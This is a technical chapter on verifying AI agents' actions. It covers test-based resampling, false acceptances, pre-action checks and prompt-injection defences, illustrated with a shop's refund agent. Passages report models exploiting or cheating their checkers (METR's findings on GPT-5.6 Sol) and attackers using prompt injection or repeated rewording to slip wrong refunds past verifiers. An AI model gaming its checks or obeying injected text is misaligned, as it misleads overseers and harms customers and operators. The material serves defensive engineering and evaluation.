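Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with a few tests per problem. Extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended ones. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, and excluded problems where the original tests rejected a program that the extended tests accepted.

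For each model, they calculated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct. This is the accuracy the model would reach if it could resample forever. The limit was lower for weaker models, and many of them could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. Resampling raises the chance that some program will pass, but a program that passes is no more likely to be correct, because each attempt comes from the same model and faces the same tests.

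In one problem, for example, the program must return the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's program also turned 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Poor tests caused much of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is out of date. The argument about the ceiling still holds for any model and any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong outputs. Resampling may still help, and a weaker model with a good enough verifier may have a ceiling above a stronger model's accuracy.

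Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a model should make if false acceptances do harm and the computation used is ignored. They gave a right program a value of 1, gave no program a value of 0, and subtracted between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. With a small penalty, the best limit was much higher for some models, including Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain why these models differed.

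Their theoretical model explains why the limit is usually low. It divides problems into easy and hard ones, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. The model solves 87% of attempts at easy problems, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. Working through these rates gives the following results, as shares of all problems:

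| Attempt | Tests accept a right program | Tests accept a wrong program | Share of these acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

The harness solves most easy problems on the first attempt, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the harness should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the good, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the good, the model should not attempt the problems.

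For the refund agent, too, repeated rejections are a sign that the case is hard. The harness cannot identify hard cases in advance, but it can send a case to an employee after one or two rejections instead of letting the agent retry until the verifier happens to accept an action.

### Newer models and tests written by models

Using a stronger model changes b. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from Stroebl and colleagues' study and calculated the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The two studies are consistent because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass the tests.

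A more accurate model can therefore improve the agent less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the shop upgrades the refund agent's model and accuracy per step rises from 93.75% to 97%, but the new model's mistakes are subtler and the verifier accepts 50% of them instead of 20%. Accepted actions would be right 98.4% of the time, slightly less often than before. An engineer should measure the verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes.

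Weak tests also inflate the scores of more recent agents. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent proposes a patch, or change to the code, and the benchmark runs tests that mostly come from the developers' own fix. The researchers used a language model to help write stronger tests. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.78%) and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

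In one case, a database password had to be converted to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The stronger tests may also reject some correct patches. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by relaxing tests that rejected equivalent solutions, but a vote among three language models decided which solutions were equivalent.

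False acceptances also seem to increase with difficulty, as the formula predicts. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and resubmitted them to the website LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a higher share of false acceptances on harder datasets. It also found that automatic marking gave higher scores than manual marking for every number of samples tried.

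People wrote the original tests in most of these studies, but an agent fixing a new bug often has to write its own, and these may be better or worse than tests written by people. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,749 right and 54,830 wrong patches for 619 programming tasks, then ran each model's tests for a task on all of that task's patches.

| Model that wrote the tests | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with no errors |
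|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

A set of tests counted as error-free only if it detected the original bug, accepted the developers' fix and judged every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests recognised both the bug and the fix on 59.3% of tasks, but were error-free on only 9.2%. One of its tests, for the web server Caddy, accepted wrong patches because it ignored the order of network addresses, which the official tests checked. It also rejected correct patches because it required an error message that nobody had asked for. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) also notes that a test may cover only one symptom of a bug even if it fails before the fix and passes after it.

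These averages imply an a/b of at least 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol's tests and at least 4.7 for Claude Opus 5's, close to the 4.9 assumed for the refund agent. The true ratios may be higher, because some runs produced no verdict and Lu and colleagues did not count these as rejections. They also removed tasks on which models easily reproduced the bug, so their results probably understate how well models do on ordinary tasks.

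Poor tests can look thorough because tools that measure how much of a program the tests run do not detect wrong expected results, as *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) warns that tests written from existing code can also inherit that code's errors.

Some evidence favours model-written tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. But the models wrote their tests with relevant context from the project, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. The comparison suggests that adding targeted tests is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that models write better tests than people would with the same information.

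Extra votes help when judges make different mistakes, so a panel of language models does not necessarily do better than a single judge. Iyengar had eight models judge answers to competition mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so a/b, the ratio of these two rates, fell slightly. On GPQA's science questions, however, the same change reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points.

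### When the verifier rejects right answers

A verifier can reject a right answer just because of its formatting. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard scoring program for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. The program marks a right answer wrong if the model phrases it differently.

If the harness allows only one attempt, false rejections reduce success. For one programming agent that Iyengar examined, adding a language model as verifier lowered the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved in a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%. With more attempts, the agent can often produce another correct patch, so Stroebl and colleagues consider false rejections less serious than false acceptances. They also say it is unclear whether verifiers ever reject every correct solution in practice.

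OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description for 82 of them (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The other 362 problems were not audited, so the true share of faulty problems could be higher.

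In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description did not mention, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other faults. Such tests can also reward recall instead of problem-solving. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the missing detail from the software's release notes.

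OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. Some tests were too strict, while others accepted incomplete solutions.

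False rejection is especially harmful when it always affects the same kind of request. Suppose a customer bought a £40 kettle on sale for £30, and the refund agent's verifier compares the refund with the list price. The verifier rejects the correct £30 refund every time. If the harness keeps resampling, the agent may eventually propose £40, which the verifier accepts. For this request, a is zero, so everything the verifier accepts is wrong. A harness that repeatedly rejects the same proposal should ask an employee to review it, since the verifier may be wrong.

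### A sound verifier with the wrong specification

Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as oracles, verifiers that never accept a wrong solution. That holds only for the formal statement the checker receives, which may not express the intended problem.

Suppose the shop wants to prove that its refund program is correct, and an engineer writes the condition "the refund is never more than the price paid". A program that always refunds zero meets this condition, and a proof checker can correctly confirm it, even though customers with valid claims receive no money. Adding "the refund equals the price paid for every returnable item" would exclude this program, but someone still has to define "returnable" to match the intended policy.

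If the aim is a satisfied customer with the right refund, b in the acceptance formula has to include wrong actions that meet the specification. A perfectly sound verifier whose specification misses one in five of the agent's mistakes has a b of 0.2. Its approval at the hard step is still right only about a fifth of the time, and a more rigorous proof checker would not improve that.

Software patches can similarly pass their tests without being acceptable to maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions.

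The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their patches after feedback, as a human developer would. METR therefore does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities. Maintainers also care about more than whether a program works. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the original tests also followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less well, so a verifier that checks only behaviour can miss several problems at once.

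### When a model exploits its checker

The false acceptances described so far were accidental. Models also sometimes satisfy a checker, or gain access to it, without doing the task. Their output can then pass no matter how well the verifier detects ordinary mistakes.

Suppose the refund agent's verifier improves until it accepts only 0.5% of ordinary mistakes. At the hard step, 91.2% of accepted actions would then be right. But if 1% of the agent's proposals exploited the verifier and always passed, that share would fall to 76.9%. These proposals would account for about two thirds of all false acceptances.

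Exploitation also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these runs:

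| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts the cheating runs as failures, but this may underestimate the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also notes that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate applies to the model in a particular harness.

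### Designing around an imperfect verifier

The agent and the verifier should have separate permissions. The agent needs an account that can read orders and propose refunds, but it should have no access to the verifier's code, expected results or past verdicts. A verifier is external partly because the agent cannot change these, and hiding them as well gives the model less to exploit. The harness should also record every attempt somewhere the agent cannot edit, so that an auditor can see how the agent reached an accepted result.

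Some checks should have no influence on the agent's attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could measure false acceptances only because they kept the extended tests out of the resampling loop. If they had used the same tests to accept programs and to measure errors, every accepted program would have counted as right. The shop could compare each refund with the item that later arrives at its warehouse. The comparison comes too late to stop a wrong payment, but it uses a fact that neither the agent nor the verifier had. If the harness told the agent when it failed such a check and let it try again, the check would become part of the verifier, and the shop would need another check to measure the remaining errors.

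Employees should also audit a random sample of accepted actions. If 98.66% of accepted actions are correct, as is ordinary for the refund agent, a sample of 300 would contain about four wrong ones. Finding none in 300 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% are wrong. Even a 1% error rate per step, however, would affect almost 10% of ten-step requests. It makes sense to take extra samples from actions that passed only after earlier rejections, where false acceptances are more likely, but the shop should report these separately from the random sample.

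Auditors need a smaller sample of rejected actions to find rules that refuse correct refunds. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a useful example because it looked for both false acceptances and false rejections. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and formed their own opinions before reading the automated analysis. They concluded that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was tests that accepted incomplete solutions, compared with only 4.1% in the automated review. An audit that relies entirely on another model may therefore overlook many false acceptances.

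Auditing is especially important if the shop plans to reuse accepted refunds as examples for the agent. *NOVA* (2026) shows that when a verifier's false-acceptance rate stays fixed while new valid results become rarer, wrong results can enter a stored collection faster than right ones. An engineer might want to save an unusual refund that passed after several attempts, but an employee should check it first.

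## Checking actions before they take effect

A programming agent can write twenty programs, test them all and keep one, but a refund agent cannot issue twenty refunds to find the right one. *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about payments in general, since each one changes the account in a way that is hard to reverse. Deletions and messages can also be hard to reverse. The shop might restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot make a customer forget a promise made in a message.

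The agent can still resample its proposals, because a refund that the harness rejects wastes only computation. How well this works depends on how much the harness can check about a refund before paying it.

### What the harness can find out in advance

| Check | What it asks about a refund | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Has the item arrived, and is it still unrefunded? | A permitted refund for the wrong item |
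| Policy rule | Does the policy allow this refund, for this amount? | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Predicted effect | What will probably happen if the shop pays? | Anything the prediction gets wrong |
| Dry run | What do the records look like with the change applied provisionally? | Effects outside the records |

The harness can do a dry run with a database transaction, which applies a group of changes provisionally and then either makes them permanent or cancels them. *Look Before You Leap*, the study with the misplaced file edit described earlier, suggests checking staged database writes this way. The refund agent's harness could stage the refund, confirm that only one item changed and that the total refunded does not exceed the price, and then make the change permanent.

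A bank transfer or an email happens outside the database, so rolling back the database transaction cannot recall it. The harness can only delay it, for example by holding large payments until an employee has reviewed them. *Look Before You Leap* points out that undoing actions after an error also does not help with silent failures, because no error is reported to trigger the undo.

### Predicting an effect without causing it

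Guo and colleagues trained a small Cohere model to write function calls and to predict how the environment would respond to them. The training data for the predictions came from logs of earlier calls. In their tests, the model only had to predict whether a call would pass the benchmark's check or produce an error. It was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always predicting the more common outcome.

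The model could then write several calls, predict the outcome of each and submit only the most promising one. A version with further training got 84.3% of calls right on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, when it wrote one candidate, and 88.4% when it wrote 64. It could also refuse to act if no candidate looked likely to succeed. But the same model writes the calls and predicts their effects, so this is not an external verifier. If the refund agent thinks the customer means the kettle when she means the toaster, it may correctly predict that the kettle refund will go through.

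*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers that choose between actions before any runs. At each step, TMAX-9B, a small model trained for command-line work, proposed eight commands. A verifier received the task, the history and the commands, but not TMAX-9B's reasoning. The harness ran only the command the verifier chose.

| How the harness chose a command | Tasks completed |
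|---|---|
| One proposal, no choice | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B picked from the whole list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B compared the commands in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B compared pairs after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol picked from the whole list | 68.0% |

TMAX-9B often generated useful commands that it could not identify as useful. Kang and colleagues used another model to review the trained verifier's disagreements with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the disagreements that this model classified as clear mistakes by the trained verifier, 67.4% involved what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment. Predicting a command's effects therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

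### Silent failures in commands and file edits

Some mistakes are detectable without predicting anything. The 9,930 shell commands in *Look Before You Leap* include 1,986 valid examples from a community-written manual. The others each contain one of four errors, in equal numbers: a program that is not installed, broken syntax, or an invalid option in its long or short form. (An option, or flag, changes how a command behaves.) The verifier is static, meaning that it examines a command without running it. It makes three checks:

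1. The shell parses the command, which exposes broken syntax.
2. A lookup confirms that the program is installed.
3. The verifier compares each option with a list extracted from the program's help text. If it finds no options in the help text, it lets the command through.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program lookup | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program lookup | 50.0% | 0% |
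| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, ignoring the most ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The option check caused all 198 false alarms. Each involved a real option that the verifier did not extract from the help text, so the error rate depends on how completely that text documents the program. The verifier extracted at least some options for 91.1% of the tools.

The perfect results for syntax and missing programs are less impressive than they look, because the verifier was bound to catch these commands. The paper describes its labels as independent of the verifier, but the same parser and lookup were used to confirm that the commands were invalid. The valid examples also included only installed programs. The paper notes that in practice these checks can wrongly reject incomplete commands, or shortcuts that the user has defined in the current session.

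The option check could still give a good agent mostly false alarms. If 4% of an agent's commands were invalid, with the same mix of errors as in the benchmark, about 64% of the alarms would be false even at the 7.0% setting. The paper sensibly recommends blocking a command only for broken syntax or a missing program, and treating a suspicious option as a warning. The whole check typically takes less than three milliseconds.

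The second half of the study covers 640 edits to 224 Python files. The correct result of each edit was fixed in advance, then lines were moved or the indentation was changed before the harness applied the edit. When edits identified their targets by line number, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. When edits quoted the text to be replaced and the harness required a unique, exact match, no edit was silently applied in the wrong place, but only 17.6% of edits to the altered files succeeded.

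Accepting approximate matches raised this to 97.7%, with 2.3% silently wrong. When an edit had several parts, silent errors rose to 39%. The study's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but completed only about half of the single edits to altered files.

A refund tool can use the same principle. If the items in an order change position, "Refund item 2" can refund the wrong item without raising an error. If the agent must also give the item's name and price, the harness can compare them with the record and refuse the refund when they do not match. This catches a wrong item number, but not an agent that has misunderstood which item the customer wants to return.

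The errors in the study were artificial. The researchers tested only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid, so the results do not show how often agents make such mistakes.

### Turning a policy into checks

Code can test some rules in a written policy, but others depend on the conversation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a harness that separates the two. Before deployment, a language model reads the policy and writes three things for each tool that changes the records: code that calculates facts from earlier tool results, a list of yes-or-no questions, and a logical rule that combines the answers.

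The airline's policy lets a customer cancel a booking only if at least one of four conditions holds: the booking was made in the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason for canceling. Code can calculate the hours since the booking, but checking whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about canceling requires reading the conversation.

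When the agent proposes a change, JevAct runs the code and passes the questions to Kev-27B, a separate model that returns probabilities instead of text. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev-27B gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the proposal fails, JevAct returns the reasons to the agent, which can revise the proposal up to twice. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the share of tasks solved all three times (pass^3), without and with JevAct.

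| Model | Airline, 50 tasks | Telecom, 114 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% → 46.0% | 11.4% → 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0% → 76.0% | 39.5% → 80.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0% → 44.0% | 28.1% → 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0% → 50.0% | 28.9% → 51.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0% → 76.0% | 57.9% → 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0% → 66.0% | 53.5% → 68.4% |

Two more models attempted only the Telecom tasks and also improved. Among them was Claude Opus 5.5, which rose from 74.6% to 82.5%.

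The large Telecom gains may have little to do with preventing wrong changes. In these tasks, agents guide customers through repairs to their phone service, and they mostly failed by giving up too early. JevAct therefore also checked for remaining required troubleshooting steps before the agent passed the customer to an employee. The researchers switched this check off for Airline because it flagged 26% of handovers in tasks that the agent had otherwise solved.

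The Telecom result also depends on which model plays the customer. The main experiment used GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b in that role, the gain disappeared, and the measured change was −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

On Airline, most of the benefit for GPT-4.1 seems to have come from the code. In a single trial of each setting, the agent solved 50% of tasks without JevAct, 57.1% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Objecting once to every proposed change, whether or not the change was correct, left the success rate at 50%. But in a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, random objections helped as much as the real checks, so the benefit for that model may have come from another round of reasoning.

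The study also tested the questions on 260 airline changes whose correctness was known. Kev objected to 32 of the 101 wrong changes and to two of the 159 right ones. It therefore approved 98.7% of the right changes (a in the acceptance formula) and 68.3% of the wrong ones (b), so its approval multiplies the odds that a change is right by only 1.4, compared with the 4.9 assumed for the refund agent. Even with better answers, the compiled questions would not have caught 42 of the wrong changes, because they covered the policy rather than the customer's request.

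### Looking for evidence against an action

To catch a permitted but unwanted action, a check has to consider facts that the policy does not list. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list, and both support its plan. But one guest has cancelled by message, and the agent never looks for reasons the list might be wrong.

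Their method, BLACKSWAN, makes the agent look for such reasons before every change. For the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. Expect: the model states what the action should achieve, such as returning £40 to the customer for her kettle.
2. Suspect: it lists up to five specific ways this could be wrong. For instance, the shop may have refunded the kettle already, or the customer may have paid a sale price.
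3. Test: it looks up the facts and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance.
4. If the model confirms any suspicion, the harness withholds the action and the agent drafts another. Otherwise, the harness carries it out.

Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions. They compared it with their reconstruction of ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence supporting an action. The table shows the share of tasks in AppWorld's harder set that Qwen3.5-27B completed.

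| Method | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No check before acting | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The ACCORD paper reports 69.8% with extended reasoning, so the reconstruction may be somewhat weaker than the original. BLACKSWAN would still be 14.9 points ahead of that score. BLACKSWAN also improved the results of three other models on AppWorld and raised success on the shopping benchmark WebShop from 38.1% to 50.8%.

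The order of the steps mattered. When the model had to write down its concerns before looking anything up, it succeeded 81.6% of the time when asked how the action could be wrong and 76.0% when asked what had to be true. When it formed its concerns while looking things up, the success rate was about 73% with either question. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model that raises and tests concerns at the same time tends to choose ones it can easily dismiss.

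For three of the four models, BLACKSWAN cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the agent without checks. It rejected 54.4% of the actions it examined, though it was more selective about the action that ends a task, rejecting it in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones.

BLACKSWAN is only partly an external verifier. Its facts come from the apps rather than from the model's memory, and the harness blocks any test that would change the records, so the model cannot create evidence to support its action. But the same model proposes the action, chooses what to check for and where to look, and interprets the result. If it doesn't raise the possibility that the order contains two kettles, it may never check.

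An engineer could move part of the verdict outside the model by having the model express a suspicion as a database query and a condition, such as "the number of earlier refunds for this item is greater than zero". Ordinary code could then check whether the condition holds. This would prevent the model from misreading the result, but the check would still depend on the model choosing the right query and condition.

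### When the agent should act

No check removes all doubt, so the harness needs a rule for acting on an uncertain proposal. Let q be the chance that the action is right, B the benefit if it is right and C the cost if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. The expected gain from acting is:

qB − (1 − q)C

This is positive when:

q > C / (B + C)

At an ordinary step, 98.66% of the refund agent's accepted actions are right, or about 73.5 for every wrong one. The agent should therefore issue a refund automatically only if a wrong refund would cost less than 73.5 times what a right one saves. Suppose an automatic refund saves the shop £5 of an employee's time, and sorting out a wrong one costs £20 on top of the money refunded. A wrong refund for a £40 kettle then costs £60, so the agent needs to be right 92.3% of the time and should act. For a £400 coffee machine, a wrong refund costs £420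 and the threshold rises to 98.8%, so an employee should take over.

The 98.66% figure applies to one step and assumes that the earlier steps were right. Issuing the refund is the eighth step, and all eight are right only 89.8% of the time. If nothing rechecks the earlier steps before the payment, issuing the refund automatically is worthwhile only if a wrong refund costs no more than 8.8 times the gain from a right one. Under that limit, even the kettle refund should go to an employee. It makes sense to repeat the most important checks just before paying.

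Each tool needs its own threshold. Looking up the wrong order does almost no harm, so the agent can look up an order on weak evidence. The harness should estimate q from audits of similar actions that the verifier accepted, because a model's stated confidence may be unreliable.

JevAct and BLACKSWAN both limit the number of revisions and, when the agent reaches the limit, let its last proposal through. JevAct does not check that proposal again, and BLACKSWAN carries it out even if the model has confirmed a suspicion. This does not lower the score on a benchmark that gives no credit for a wrong action or an unfinished task, since C is then zero. In a shop, where a wrong payment costs money, the case should go to an employee instead.

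### When someone is trying to cause a mistake

The decision rule also assumes that the agent's future errors will resemble its past ones. An attacker can break this assumption by looking for cases in which the checks fail. If ten differently worded messages each have an independent 20% chance of getting a wrong refund past the verifier, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed. The harness should therefore limit failed attempts per customer as well as per request.

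In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that the model processes, causing it to do something its operator or user did not intend. The text might be a customer's message, an email, a web page or a comment in a database. The model receives its real instructions and the attacker's text in the same prompt and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that better prompts, training or attack detectors can provide guarantees while agents remain free to do anything. They recommend restricting the agent instead. Once it has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe several ways to arrange this:

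| Design | What hostile text can still influence | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the request itself | It cannot react to results or handle requests that nobody foresaw |
| The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | The arguments of those actions and the text of messages | It cannot change its plan after seeing the data |
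| One model has tools but never reads outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | The content that the second model returns | Some tasks do not divide this way |
| The harness removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The original choice of action | The reply cannot respond to details in the message |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her manager. If the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing her manager, instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot make it delete files or send another email, but they can still change what the email to her manager contains.

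In CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model writes a complete program for the task before the harness processes any untrusted data, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it. The program can call tools and can pass outside text to models that have no tools. Hostile text can change the values that pass through the program but cannot add a step.

Committing to a plan protects the refund agent less, because the customer's message is both the request and the untrusted text. A dishonest customer can influence the plan from the start. The closed action space is more useful here, because nothing the customer writes can give the agent access to anyone else's orders as long as the harness, not the model, identifies her.

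### Enforcing limits on tool calls

A fixed plan is too rigid for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, the agent cannot choose its tools until it has read the email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the limits on the agent's tool calls change during the task. A language model writes a policy based on the user's request, listing the permitted tools and the values their arguments may take. Ordinary code then blocks every call that the policy does not allow.

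As the agent learns more, the language model can propose changes to the policy. A logic solver checks whether a change would permit anything new. The harness automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, but changes that add permissions need approval. Hostile text might therefore cause the model to request a new permission, but the model can't grant the request itself.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks. Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which selected a set of tools in advance but didn't check the arguments passed to them, stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work.

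These tests approved every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore did not contribute to the low attack rates, which show that the language model usually wrote sensible policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each new permission on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes there added permissions, so the reviewer had few changes to check. This matters because tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn.

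*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax those policies. Requiring a person to approve such changes reduces the second risk, provided that person understands the request. Shi and colleagues found that most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

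Stronger restrictions can also make an agent less useful. According to Shi and colleagues, CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent can complete and requires engineers to change its internal design, whereas Progent only sits between the agent and its tools. CaMeL competes with their own system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences, including these two, against attacks that a separate model rewrites over up to six rounds. It measures how often the attacks succeed and how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes. A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence that a defence works, because a real attacker can adapt.

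### What an attacker can still do with permitted actions

A permitted action can still be the one an attacker wants. A customer might claim that a working kettle is broken, or persuade the agent to refund the more expensive of two returnable items. Both refunds meet the preconditions, and Progent would allow them if its policy permitted such refunds. The agent can also send the customer a false or embarrassing message without making a forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues state that Progent is not meant to prevent attacks that affect only an agent's text.

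The closed action space at least limits the loss. If the agent can refund only this customer's returnable items, once each and at the price she paid, she can obtain at most their total price. The shop can reduce the loss further by paying only after the item reaches the warehouse, or by referring refunds above a certain total to an employee. For messages, the harness can insert the refund amount from the shop's records, remove links the shop has not approved, and leave the rest to the agent.

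## Retrying with error messages

When a check rejects an action, the harness can let the agent try again. It can resample by sending the original prompt unchanged, or ask for a repair by including the failed output, its diagnostic or both in the prompt. The evidence is mixed on whether language models do better with repair, though people usually do better after reading an error message.

### Finding out what failed

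The harness should first check whether the model made a mistake. If the shop's database times out, there may be nothing wrong with the agent's request, so the harness should wait briefly and send the same request again without involving the model. If the database returns an error because the order number does not exist, the same request would fail again, so the model has to change it.

A timeout during a refund needs more care, because the shop may have already paid. Before repeating the call, the harness should check whether the refund went through or attach a reference number that lets the payment system detect a duplicate.

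Temporary faults should have their own retry limit, and their messages should stay out of the model's prompt. In the experiments on mathematical proofs in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) reran a crashed verifier up to three times. If it still crashed, they counted the attempt as a failure and added the crash message to the history shown to the model. A model that reads such a message may change a correct part of its answer.

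Sometimes the task itself causes the error. Thirty of Li and Li's problems used notation that their version of the proof checker's library no longer supported, and all 6,360 attempts at them failed with the same error. If the same message comes back whatever the model writes, someone should check the task and the verifier.

### Setting up the retry

Once the harness knows that the model has to change something, four decisions remain:

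1. How far back to go. The shop may refuse a refund at step eight because the agent picked the wrong item at step three. Another attempt at step eight cannot fix that.
2. What the next prompt contains.
3. How many attempts to allow.
4. What to do when the attempts run out.

The second decision has the most options:

| Added to the original prompt | Possible benefit | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
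| Nothing | The new attempt does not inherit the old mistake | The model may make the same mistake again |
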